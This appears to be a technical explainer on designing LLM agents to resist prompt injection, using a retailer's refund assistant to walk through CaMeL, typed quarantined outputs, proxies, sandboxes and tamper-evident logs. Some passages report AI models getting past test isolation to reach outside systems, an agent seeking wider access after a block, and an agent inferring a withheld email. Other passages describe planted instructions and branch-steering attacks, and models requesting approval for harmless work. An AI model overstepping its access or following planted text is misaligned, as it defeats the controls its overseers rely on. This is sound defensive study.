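He called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. The design also treats everything the user types as trusted, including any customer's message that a clerk pastes in. To avoid this, the retailer would have to give the message its own field, which the harness sends only to the quarantined model.

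*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a further weakness. In its example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, but if an attacker has planted text in the notes, it may return the attacker's address instead. The document then goes to the wrong person even though the privileged model's plan hasn't changed.

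### How CaMeL runs a request

CaMeL, the system that Debenedetti and colleagues built, keeps the two models but adds a record of where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the steps, which would work like this if a clerk asked the assistant to refund what a customer's message requests:

1. A planner, the privileged model, sees the clerk's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the message. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python.
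2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs a fact from the message, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which has no tools and must return a value of a stated type.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. A value derived from another inherits its label.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, and can allow the call, refuse it or ask a person.

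The planner's program could be:

```
message = read_message(case)

amount = ask_reader("How much does the customer want back?",
                    message, type=Pence)
reason = ask_reader("Why does the customer want it back?",
                    message, type=Reason)

refund(order=case.order, amount=amount, reason=reason)
```

The retailer's policy can then treat the three arguments differently:

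| Argument | Source | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The clerk's open case | Refuse any order number that came from a message |
| Amount | The customer's message | Ask a supervisor if it is above £50 |
| Reason | The customer's message | Refuse any value that isn't on the list |

Suppose the message contains a hidden instruction to change the payout account. Even if the assistant had a function for that, the program doesn't call it, and the planner finished the program before any model read the message. But planted text could still lead the quarantined model to return £240 instead of £180, and the program would then request a refund of £240. The policy stops that request from going straight through.

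*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the protection against new actions control-flow integrity. It means that an agent can make only the tool calls that a plan allows, and that the plan depends only on trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which of the plan's branches the program takes, but can't add a branch. Protecting the values inside a call, such as the £240 amount, depends on the policies, which somebody has to write and maintain. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this burden and the risk that users will tire of approving exceptions.

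### What CaMeL costs

*Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of the benchmark's attacks.

Later tests have found much larger losses with some models. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models. The rate of successful attacks fell from 41.5% to zero, but the task completion rate also fell, from 61.9% to 30.9%. They allowed the planner three attempts instead of the original study's ten, though they put the original study's completion rate at only about 35%.

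*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested several defences on newly written cases. CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 17.5% to 2.5%, the lowest rate in the comparison, but completed only 27.5% of tasks. Another defence, PromptArmor, let 7.5% of attacks through and completed 90% of tasks. Every rate is a multiple of 2.5%, so the test may have used as few as 40 cases.

The loss seems to shrink as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AssetOpsBench, in which one agent delegates parts of professional tasks to four others. Running CaMeL in each agent reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The planner has to write the code that processes a tool's output before seeing that output, so they first had to add exact descriptions of what each tool returns.

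The benefit is also harder to measure with strong models. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks never succeeded against an undefended GPT-5.5 and succeeded 1.5% of the time against Fable 5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt to their target still succeed against frontier models. For such models, the main reason to use CaMeL is its guarantee, which also covers attacks that the benchmark doesn't include.

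### When one agent calls another

That guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill et al. asked a system of three agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. One agent queried the database, one sent messages, and the third coordinated the other two. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outsider.

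The database agent and the coordinator kept the planted text away from their planners, but the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as its user's instructions and added a line that emailed the details to the outsider. A rule about who may receive email could have stopped this attack, but the experiment ran without any policies on values.

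As a remedy, multi-CaMeL splits each request that one agent sends another into an instruction and a set of named values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planner receives the names of the values but not their contents. The retailer would need the same rule if its assistant sent a French message to a translation agent. The assistant could send the instruction "translate this", with the message as a separate value.

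Across the five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL's task completion rate was on average 3.2 percentage points lower than ordinary CaMeL's.

### Planning without looking

If the planner never sees untrusted content, text planted there can't choose its actions. But the planner also can't adapt to anything useful in that content. A customer may want a replacement table instead of a refund, but a program written before anyone read the message won't include a step for sending one. If the user asks for whatever Alice's email requests to be done, the planner has almost nothing to plan from.

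Hu and colleagues tested a bug-fixing agent on real software faults, with attacks planted in the bug reports. The undefended agent fixed 61.2% of the faults, but attacks succeeded 97.0% of the time. When a quarantined model read the report and could send nothing to the model that edited the code, no attacks succeeded, but the agent fixed no faults.

A planner can prepare for some surprises by writing extra branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner wrote the whole program before seeing the screen, including how to handle cookie banners and failed clicks. The programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier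 models. A task counted as solved if any of a set number of attempts succeeded, so a single attempt may do worse.

Attackers can also exploit each branch in a plan. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The plan included dismissing cookie banners, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site without departing from its plan. They call this branch steering. Policies help little here, because a click can't be evaluated without knowing what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues suggest comparing the screen with the page's underlying code or asking a second model, but they also built attacks designed to defeat each check.

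An agent can also reach a state that none of its branches cover. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) treats it as an open question how a planner that can't see the screen could recover without weakening the separation.

Other designs let the planner respond to events in a limited way. FIDES, a close relative of CaMeL, calls its planner again after every step but hides untrusted values from it. *APPA* (2026) works inside an ordinary agent and creates isolated branches only when needed. If a rule blocks a step, its software works out which missing prerequisite or permission would allow that step. The system in *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) shows a model one element of a web page at a time, so the text on a button can influence only the decision about that button. Planted text can still lead the system to the wrong part of a page, which may prevent it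 from finishing the task.

The right compromise depends on the application. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) examines ten applications, from simple assistants to software engineering agents.

### Returning only numbers and fixed choices

Willison's exception for fixed categories can be extended to other kinds of data. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2026) let the quarantined model return whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a list that the developer has checked. It can return several of these together but no free text, so planted text cannot reach the acting model as a sentence. A long enough list of numbers could still spell out an instruction one letter at a time, so Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists. A developer should also limit the size of each number, because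 a single large number could encode an instruction too.

They built three agents this way:

| Agent | What the quarantined model returns | Tasks completed, before and after | Successful attacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% |
| Scheduling | The time slots that the other person suggested | 90.0%, 91.0% | 63.0%, 0% |
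| Bug fixing | The type of bug, the likely difficulty, and where to look in the code | 68.3%, 45.0% | 98.9%, 0% |

The shopping agent chooses products partly based on their reviews, which anyone can write. For each review, the quarantined model scores how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The acting model receives the number of reviews and the median scores. It still reads the rest of the page, so the design assumes that sellers haven't planted malicious text in their product descriptions. The undefended agent completed only about a fifth of its tasks, so this test can't show how much the defense would reduce a better agent's completion rate.

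The scheduling agent arranges meetings by email. An attacker replies with an instruction to reveal everything in the user's calendar. In the protected version, the acting model receives only the suggested time slots from the reply and chooses one that suits the user. The meeting description goes into the calendar without passing through the acting model.

Bug fixing was much harder to adapt, because the explanation in a bug report often matters. The quarantined model returns file numbers, line numbers and choices from fixed lists. A planner that hasn't seen the report uses these to write three possible repair plans. A quarantined judge then reads the report and returns the number of the best plan. Text planted in the report could lead the judge to choose the worst plan but couldn't add a new one. Considerable work went into the quarantined model's output fields, but the agent still fixed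 about a third fewer bugs than the undefended version.

The designer has to decide in advance which facts the acting model will need. That works well for a meeting time, but a bug report may depend on a detail that no field can express.

### Twin Agent's short hints

Hu and colleagues, in a July 2026 preprint, propose a design with two nearly identical agents. The Explore Agent reads everything, including untrusted text, but can't act. Only the Safe Agent can act, and it sees just trusted material and very short free-text hints from the Explore Agent.

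The idea comes from a form of compression that stores only what has changed. The Explore Agent can see what the Safe Agent has done so far, so it doesn't need to summarise the whole bug report. It sends only the missing information that matters for the next step. If T is the trusted material, U the untrusted material and I the Safe Agent's history, the ideal hint H minimises

D(safe action given T, H and I; original action given T, U and I),

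subject to

length(H) ≤ b.

D measures how much the Safe Agent's next action differs from what an undefended agent would do, and b is the limit on the hint's length, which was 200 characters on AgentDojo and 100 in the other tests. The formula states the goal, and no software calculates it. The Explore Agent is a language model instructed to send only what is missing. A detector, also a language model, blocks hints that look like attacks.

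| Test | Model | Tasks completed, before and after | Successful attacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 61.2%, 62.5% | 97.0%, 0% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9%, 62.9% | 41.5%, 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | GPT-5.2 | 95.0%, 95.0% | 10.0%, 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7%, 93.3% | 26.7%, 3.3% |

(DecodingTrust-Agent is a benchmark of agents with many tools. This test used 60 of its customer management and finance tasks.)

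The AgentDojo average does not show that completion of messaging tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7% while the other three areas improved. Twin Agent did much better on bug fixing than the typed design, which lost 23 percentage points with the same model, but the two studies used different selections of bugs.

Its security depends on the assumption that a short text can't both pass the detector and manipulate a strong model. Hu and colleagues tested this by using another model to search for 20 malicious hints, none of which made the Safe Agent misbehave on its next step. They then planted an instruction in the bug reports that told the Explore Agent to copy a hint word for word, which it always did. Over complete tasks, malicious hints passed the detector in 57 of 232 cases, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11 of those 57 (4.7% of all 232).

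When Hu and colleagues repeated those 11 tasks five times each, the attack never succeeded. Its earlier successes were therefore partly luck, but an attacker can file more bug reports and try again. The tests didn't include attacks that change as the task proceeds, because testing them would have cost too much, and Hu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. Longer hints helped the agent fix more bugs but also made attacks more successful. With hints of up to 100 characters, the agent cost about twice as much to run as an undefended one.

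### The customer's email on order 4417

The refund desk needs very little from a customer's message. Suppose customers write through their accounts on the retailer's website, and the retailer wants an assistant to prepare refunds before a clerk opens a case. One customer explains that the table from order 4417 is on its way back and asks for a refund. Hidden text in the same message asks for a new payout account. The quarantined model reads all of this and returns two values:

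```
order    4417
reason   returned
```

The reason must be "returned", "damaged", "missing" or "other", and a message marked "other" always goes to a clerk. Ordinary code confirms that order 4417 belongs to the account that sent the message. The £180 comes from the warehouse record and the card from the payment record. The request for a new payout account is not passed on, because neither field can hold it.

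The amount of information that can pass is easy to calculate. If a channel can carry N different messages, its capacity is log₂ N bits. A customer with five orders and four possible reasons can produce 20 combinations:

log₂(5 × 4) ≈ 4.3 bits.

By comparison, a hint of exactly 100 characters, drawn from the 95 that can be typed on an ordinary English keyboard, can carry 100 × log₂ 95, or about 657 bits. Twin Agent can also send a new hint at every step. The refund assistant gives up nearly all of that flexibility, and in return an attacker who fully controls the quarantined model can only choose one of 20 combinations.

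Some of those combinations are false:

| The quarantined model returns | What really happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4417, returned | The table is back in the warehouse | £180 waits for a supervisor |
| 4417, missing | The table arrived and the customer still has it | The warehouse record can't settle it |
| 4398, returned | The customer kept everything from that order | The code finds no return and refuses |
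| 4417, other | The table is back in the warehouse | A clerk handles it, with some delay |

The false claim that the table is missing is the dangerous one because both values have the right type and the order belongs to the customer. *SPA* (2026) also requires its quarantined model to follow a fixed format, but still treats the output as untrusted because correctly formatted values can be false. The customer might not need a hidden instruction, since an ordinary lie would produce the same two values.

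It also works like branch steering, because a claim that goods have come back triggers a check of the warehouse record, while a claim that they never arrived avoids it. The retailer should therefore protect the branch that handles non-arrival at least as well, for example by checking the carrier's delivery record and sending every such claim to a supervisor, whatever the parcel's value.

The supervisor's screen still shows the customer's message, because a person may notice something the two values leave out. Separation keeps the customer's words away from the model that acts, but a persuasive message can still mislead the supervisor.

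### When the planner is wrong

Separating the two parts does not correct a planner that misunderstands a trusted request. Suppose a clerk asks the assistant to refund the table on order 4417, and the planner writes a program that refunds the whole order. The resulting £240 refund uses nothing from the customer's message, so a CaMeL policy that checks only where values came from would allow it. The same policy might block a correct refund of £180 because that figure came from the customer.

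CaMeL turns the planner's output into code, and Christodorescu and colleagues point out that other software can analyse it. The code can still be wrong, so the retailer still needs to check the £240 refund against the warehouse record and have a supervisor review it.

For work as narrow as refunds, the retailer can avoid planning mistakes by removing the planner. Once the quarantined model has returned an order and a reason, the remaining steps are nearly always the same, so a programmer can write them once and test them. The only remaining model has no tools, much like OpenSSH's unprivileged child process during login. The drawback is that unusual requests must wait for a clerk. If the customer wants to exchange the table for a chair, for example, the quarantined model can only return "other".

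## Isolating the interface, and what the layers achieve together

The checks on the £180 refund protect the retailer only if every refund has to pass through them. A program with a valid credential and direct access to the payments service could skip the permission rules, the supervisor and the final check of the approval. The retailer therefore has to control where it keeps the credential, what the assistant's software can connect to, and who can edit the policy and the logs.

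### Where the payment credential lives

In the simplest arrangement, the harness attaches the payment credential to each call. The model can't read the harness's memory, so this may be acceptable while the assistant has only two functions. It becomes much riskier if the retailer adds a tool that runs short scripts, perhaps to total the items in a large return. A script on the harness's machine might be able to read and use the credential.

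A safer place for the credential is a proxy, a separate program on another machine that stands between the harness and the payments service. (A tool server, which offers functions to agents through the Model Context Protocol, can do the same job.) A refund then takes this route:

1. The harness sends the proxy the refund request, with a short-lived token that identifies the clerk and the assistant.
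2. The proxy checks the request against the policy and, for £180, confirms that a supervisor has approved it.
3. The proxy attaches the payment credential, which the harness never receives, and forwards the request.
4. The payments service makes the final check, commit-time authorization, in the same transaction that records the refund.
5. The proxy passes the result back to the harness.

The table shows what happens if a script on the harness's machine tries other routes.

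| What the script tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Connecting to the payments service | The network blocks it, because only the proxy has a route |
| The same, after someone misconfigures the network | The service refuses, because the script has no credential |
| The same, with the harness's own token | The service refuses, because the token is valid only at the proxy |
| Asking the proxy for £600 | The proxy refuses, because the amount is above the limit |
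| Asking the proxy for £45 on order 4417 | The refund goes through |

The proxy cannot block the £45 request, because the request is valid. The proxy does limit the script to refunds that the assistant could already have made.

Other programs and people can legitimately call the payments service. A clerk can refund a customer directly, as the colleague did with the £100 at 14:07. Rules that apply to everybody, such as never refunding more than the customer paid, therefore belong in the payments service, and the proxy needs only the rules specific to the assistant. The retailer also has to look for forgotten callers, such as an old test account or an overnight job with a shared password, because each is a way around the proxy.

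### Checking both the request and the response

In August 2026, Millstone and colleagues described a proxy of this kind. It keeps the service's credential on its own side and gets the calling agent's identity from the platform, so the agent can't claim to be another one. Responses also pass through the proxy, which can remove records or fields before the model reads them. The proxy holds any request that needs approval, and the approval releases only that request. Neither the agent nor the approver gains direct access to the service.

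Their results show why the location of the check matters. They compared agents with no data rules, agents with six data rules in the prompt, and agents with the same prompt plus the proxy.

| Share of trials in which | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Prompt and proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| An exact protected value appeared in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
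| A forbidden change went through | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |

The prompt made agents more discreet in their answers but only slightly reduced their improper reads and actions. Adding a second model to review the answers hardly helped. In tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 58.6% of trials still failed in at least one of these ways, compared with 61.9% without the reviewer. The reviewer saw each answer only after the data had reached the model or the change had gone through.

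A proxy can remove a field from a tool's output only if it has a description of the output that lists that field. Millstone and colleagues cite a count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular servers declared their output format. For the rest, somebody has to write and maintain the description.

An agent can also work out a value that has been withheld from it. In 4 of 1,065 trials with the proxy, the agent guessed a protected email address from the person's name and the organisation's usual format, and included it in its answer.

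Agents fulfilled fewer requests with the proxy, but the drop doesn't measure false denials because 12 of the 71 tasks asked for something that the policy was supposed to refuse or hold. Only five tasks made requests that should have passed unchanged. Agents fulfilled 90.0% of these, but five tasks are too few to show how the proxy would affect ordinary work. Millstone and colleagues work for Redpanda, a company that runs its own version of the system. The version they tested can hold a request for approval but can't resume it afterwards.

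### A sandbox for the assistant's software

The proxy controls access to the payments service. To limit everything else that software on the harness's machine can reach, the retailer needs a sandbox, an operating-system boundary around files, programs and network connections. The boundary also covers any program that the sandboxed software starts. The refund assistant needs very little:

```
Read      its own program files
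Write     one temporary folder, emptied after each case
Run       no other programs
Connect   the model provider, the approval service, the refund proxy
```

Someone who exploits a flaw in the harness still can't open the customer database or send data to a server of their choice. But a permitted service may have wider internet access than the sandbox allows, so the retailer has to limit that service's connections as well.

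Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox for agents that use a web browser. It applies its policy to the web requests that clicks produce, because a policy about the clicks themselves is of little use. A request to pay a refund has a recognisable address and fields, wherever the button is on the page.

Isolation needs to be tested before anyone relies on it. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported that their models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but the test machines were connected, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew. Anthropic thinks that carefully checking every internet connection beforehand would have helped. OpenAI had controls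 in place, but its models got past them. The remedies in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) include continuous tests of the boundaries and network isolation that should hold even if one program or supporting service is compromised.

### Tools whose behaviour is unknown

Suppose the retailer buys a tool that translates customers' messages from French. Its description lists only text translation, but the tool might also send a copy of each message to its maker's analytics service. Only an ordinary request and an ordinary translation would pass through a proxy in front of the tool.

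Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, propose a design for such tools that combines code analysis with small sandboxes:

1. The tool's developer puts a sandbox around each operation that affects the outside world, such as writing a file. The sandbox takes its limits from the individual call.
2. An analyser reads the tool's code and produces a synopsis, a list of the kinds of effect the tool can have. It also checks that the developer used the sandboxes and that nothing in the code can change their limits.
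3. The tool server sends the synopsis to the agent's software when they connect.
4. Before each call, a policy engine on the user's side compares the synopsis with the policy for the current task, and blocks the call if the tool could have a forbidden effect outside a sandbox.
5. If the call can go ahead, the policy engine sends the limits for that call, such as writing only to the project folder and making no network connections.

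The design needs both parts because the analyser has to cover every possible run of the code. It can detect that a tool writes files, but the file name may come from the agent's request. The sandbox has the actual name at run time and can then allow or block the write.

Adam and colleagues tested the design on a tool server for programmers, using three scenarios. Each scenario had an intended version and a version with an unwanted effect: writing a secret key to the wrong folder, reporting usage statistics during work on private code, or publishing a project that contained a secret key.

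| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Unwanted effects blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox around the whole server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and a sandbox for each operation | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The sandbox around the whole server had fixed rules. It blocked a legitimate edit to a settings file, and it allowed network access even when the project contained a secret.

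Three scenarios show only that the design can work, and Adam and colleagues assumed that each task already came with the right policy. Their analyser reads programs in Rust, and they expect more false denials with Python and JavaScript, which are harder to analyse. Their network limits apply to whole domains, so the limits can't allow an agent to read posts on a website while blocking it from publishing there.

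The tool's maker has to cooperate too. If the translation tool runs on the maker's computers, the retailer needs proof that they are running the same code the analyser read. Without that proof, the retailer can at least remove names, addresses and order numbers from messages before sending them.

### Adding the layers one at a time

Most studies test a single protection, so they can't show how much each one adds to the others. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, a September preprint, built a system in stages and measured each stage. (Jing also wrote the gate that separates interpreting a command from deciding on it.) The finished system divides the work between four roles:

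- The planner drafts an action.
- The policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks for approval. If nobody answers, the gate refuses.
- The executor runs an action only after the gate has allowed it or someone has approved it, and first rechecks the approval.
- The auditor reviews the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

The planner can't approve its own draft, for the same reason the clerk on order 4417 can't approve the refund. Jing assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent but can't change the gate, the policy or the log.

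The 313 test cases fall into five groups:

| Group | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 54 |
| Openly dangerous operations | 74 |
| Dangerous operations in disguise | 122 |
| Changes after approval, and forged or reused approvals | 31 |
| Broken parts, such as a missing policy file | 32 |

The main results concern the disguised operations, which express a forbidden action in a way that a simple rule may not recognise. Five of them could never have run, leaving 117. Jing compared eight versions of the system, and the table shows five of them.

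| Version | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 115 (98.3%) | 0% |
| A gate that checks commands as text | 51 (43.6%) | 0% |
| All four roles | 36 (30.8%) | 0% |
| The same, with a check of each file's exact contents | 36 (30.8%) | 0% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | 11.1% |

(Of the other three versions, one accepted only structured requests, so it faced just 18 of these attacks. The other two are intermediate versions that don't isolate the effect of any one protection.)

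An attack counts as successful if the system allowed it or asked for approval. This is cautious, because the agent might be able to answer its own request, and a careful supervisor would lower the rates. But on a separate measure, the system wrongly allowed 23.0% of operations, so the 7.7% figure doesn't represent its performance on every kind of danger.

The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that got past everything else. The final rate is therefore a product:

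36/117 × 9/36 = 9/117, or 7.7%.

The fraction of remaining attacks that the sandbox stops depends on which attacks the gate lets through. With a different gate, the same sandbox might stop nearly all of them or almost none, so a developer can't multiply a gate's rate from one study by a sandbox's rate from another.

Checking the exact contents of files raised the share of post-approval changes that were blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%, but made no difference against disguised attacks. An earlier version had tied each approval only to a description of the action. In two of seven tests, someone could get a script approved, replace its contents and delete a decoy file. After Jing tied approvals to the exact bytes that would run, none of the seven replacements ran. Jing also made each approval valid only once, which raised the share of replays blocked from 77.8% to 100%.

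In the final version, all the refusals of ordinary tasks came from the sandbox. It refused 11 of 54 (20.4%), but five of these refusals were errors in Jing's simulation of the sandbox, which had treated reading as writing. The other six (11.1%) occurred mainly because the gate allowed writing to the workspace and the temporary area, while the sandbox allowed it only in the session's own folder.

The 7.7% figure also comes from the simulation. To check it, Jing ran 94 of the disguised attacks against the real sandbox. The outcome depended on the sandbox in 66 of them, and five of those 66 had an effect (7.6%). The two rates are close partly by chance, because the five attacks that succeeded were not the five predicted by the simulation. Three of the five deleted files inside the workspace, and the agent's own temporary files confounded the result of a fourth. The fifth deleted a file outside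 the workspace. The simulation was based on the assumption that a sandbox that blocks writing to a location also blocks deleting from it, which was not true everywhere.

A comparison of 88 attacks with the real sandbox on and off gives stronger evidence that it helps. With the sandbox off, 45 attacks that it had stopped succeeded, and no attack that had succeeded with it on failed.

Jing, the study's only author, built the system and wrote its tests, and all the experiments ran on one Windows computer. Jing has submitted the study for publication. The size of each step could differ considerably on another system, but Jing compared results with the sandbox actually switched on and off, so its contribution is hard to dismiss as a product of the simulation.

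### Asking the model to be careful

Jing also tested whether instructions alone could replace the gate. Three models, prompted to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, each judged 150 of the cases five times.

| | Disguised attacks permitted | Ordinary tasks not run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 of 59 | 1 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56 of 59 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59 of 59 | 0 of 30 |
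| Jing's full system | 9 of 117 | 6 of 54 |

The models did better than these numbers suggest, because asking for approval counts as permitting the action, and the prompt told them to ask. GPT-6 Astra asked in 32.7% of its calls and never refused. The gate is scored by the same rule, but it can refuse outright. The models also judged fewer cases than the gate.

A better argument against relying on a prompt is that the models answered inconsistently. Depending on the model, all five answers agreed in only 48.7–71.3% of cases, even at the setting that should produce the least variation. The models also asked about a lot of harmless work. On ordinary tasks, Claude Opus 5 asked in 28.0% of its calls and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 62.7%. A gate with fixed rules gives the same answer to a case every time, though that answer can be wrong.

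### Why approval must leave the sandbox on

When a sandbox blocks a legitimate task, it is a mistake to ask the user for approval and then run the action outside the sandbox, even though this is the quickest fix. The user approves one action as it appears on the screen, but outside the sandbox the program can do anything the user's account can do.

It also removes the sandbox exactly when the other checks have failed, as they did for the 27 disguised attacks that only the sandbox stopped in Jing's tests. The outcome would then depend on whether the approver noticed the danger, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command they saw.

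In one of Jing's tests, an agent asked, unprompted, for wider access after an operation was blocked. The system refused because nobody was there to approve the request. If a person were present, the agent could try to persuade them, which Jing names as a real risk that the study didn't measure.

The better fix for the six refused tasks is for an administrator to make the gate's limits and the sandbox's limits match. For a task with an unusual need, an approval could add one folder or one connection for one command and leave every other restriction in place. At the refund desk, the supervisor's approval lets the proxy forward a single £180 refund, but the harness still has no payment credential and no connection to the payments service.

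### A log that the agent can't edit

As with the policy and the approval settings, the assistant must not be able to edit the log, because it could then hide what it did. The log also can't depend on the model's account of events, which may be wrong if the model has been manipulated, so the harness, the proxy and the approval service should write the records themselves.

Shah and Kathrotia recommend linking the records in a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and any change to the data gives a different fingerprint. Each record's hash also covers the one before it:

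hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁),

where rᵢ is record number i and H is the function that calculates the hash. If someone deletes the record of the £100 refund, the next record no longer matches. Someone who can rewrite the whole log could recalculate every hash after the deletion, so the retailer should regularly copy the latest one to a system with a different administrator.

For the refund on order 4417, a useful record would contain:

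- the clerk, the assistant and the exact request
- the source of each argument, such as the warehouse record for the £180
- each check and its result
- the approval's identifier and the number of times anyone has used it
- the time according to the harness's clock
- the payment's reference, or the reason for the refusal

The record can link to a copy of the customer's message in a restricted store instead of containing the message. An identifier and a keyed hash, which nobody can recreate without a secret key, are enough for the link.

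How much a log should contain depends on the agent. Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 240 simulated runs, half with planted faults, such as reusing an approval or losing one of the user's restrictions while summarising a long conversation. A log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7% of the faults, and the full records revealed 98.3%. Neither raised a false alarm. The researchers chose faults that their records were designed to reveal, so the gap could be smaller in practice. The refund assistant also has no long-term memory, which removes some of these faults. Overhead isn't much of an obstacle, since a record averaged 524 bytes and most kinds took about 12–22 millionths of a second to write.

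A log can also lose records without any attacker. When two programs wrote to Jing's log at the same time, 9.66% of the records disappeared, rising to 21.93% with four programs and 31.32% with eight. Jing fixed this by making each program lock the file and wait until its record was on the disk. After that, no records were lost in repeated tests, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The software that read the log also skipped damaged lines silently until Jing added a check that counts them.

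The log also slowed the system as it grew, because the executor looked up approvals in it. With 50,000 lines, finding a new approval took 164 milliseconds. After Jing changed the search to start from the newest entry, it took less than one millisecond. He estimates that a system making a few hundred decisions a day would reach 50,000 lines in a month or two, so a test with an empty log would not reveal the problem.

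### Testing the interface

The retailer can test the whole interface on a copy of the payments service with invented customers and no real money. Five measures cover most of what the retailer needs to know.

| Measure | Calculation | Test at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked | Attacks with no forbidden effect ÷ attacks tried | Request £600, refund order 4471, reuse an approval, connect to the payments service directly |
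| False denials | Legitimate requests refused ÷ legitimate requests | Replay last month's genuine refunds |
| Prompts per task | Approval requests ÷ tasks | Count them for each supervisor and each hour |
| Delay | Time from request to payment, with and without the checks | Measure the software and the wait for a supervisor separately |
| Completeness of the log | Payments with a full record ÷ all payments | Compare the log with the bank's own list of payments |

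The first two measures should be reported together, because an interface that refuses everything blocks every attack and every legitimate request. The reasons for refusals also need checking, because a percentage can include refusals caused by bugs. One of the four defects that Jing found in his own system was a programming error that made two parts of the gate fail every time. The gate treated each failure as a refusal, so the error made the system look stricter and therefore safer.

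Jing found all four defects by running tests rather than by reviewing the design. Some tests need to let an action run against a decoy, since a recorded refusal doesn't prove that nothing happened. Others should break the interface on purpose, for example by removing the policy file or making the log unwritable. Jing's system refused to act in 87.5% of such cases, so even a design meant to stop when something breaks may sometimes keep acting.

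Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. Nine successes in 117 attacks give a 95% interval of 4.1% to 14.0%, and six refusals in 54 ordinary tasks give 5.2% to 22.2%. Even if none of 100 attacks succeeds, the true rate could still be about 3%. That calculation treats the attacks as a random sample, whereas a real attacker will keep looking for one that works. The retailer should add each new attack it learns about to the test and rerun the whole set whenever the model, policy or network changes.

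Because of approval fatigue, the retailer should count prompts on a busy day as well as an average one. If a supervisor gets 200 requests on the Monday after a sale, the retailer should send its fake requests, which test the supervisor's attention, on that Monday too. That is also a good day to compare the log with the bank's list, because many programs will be writing to the log at once.
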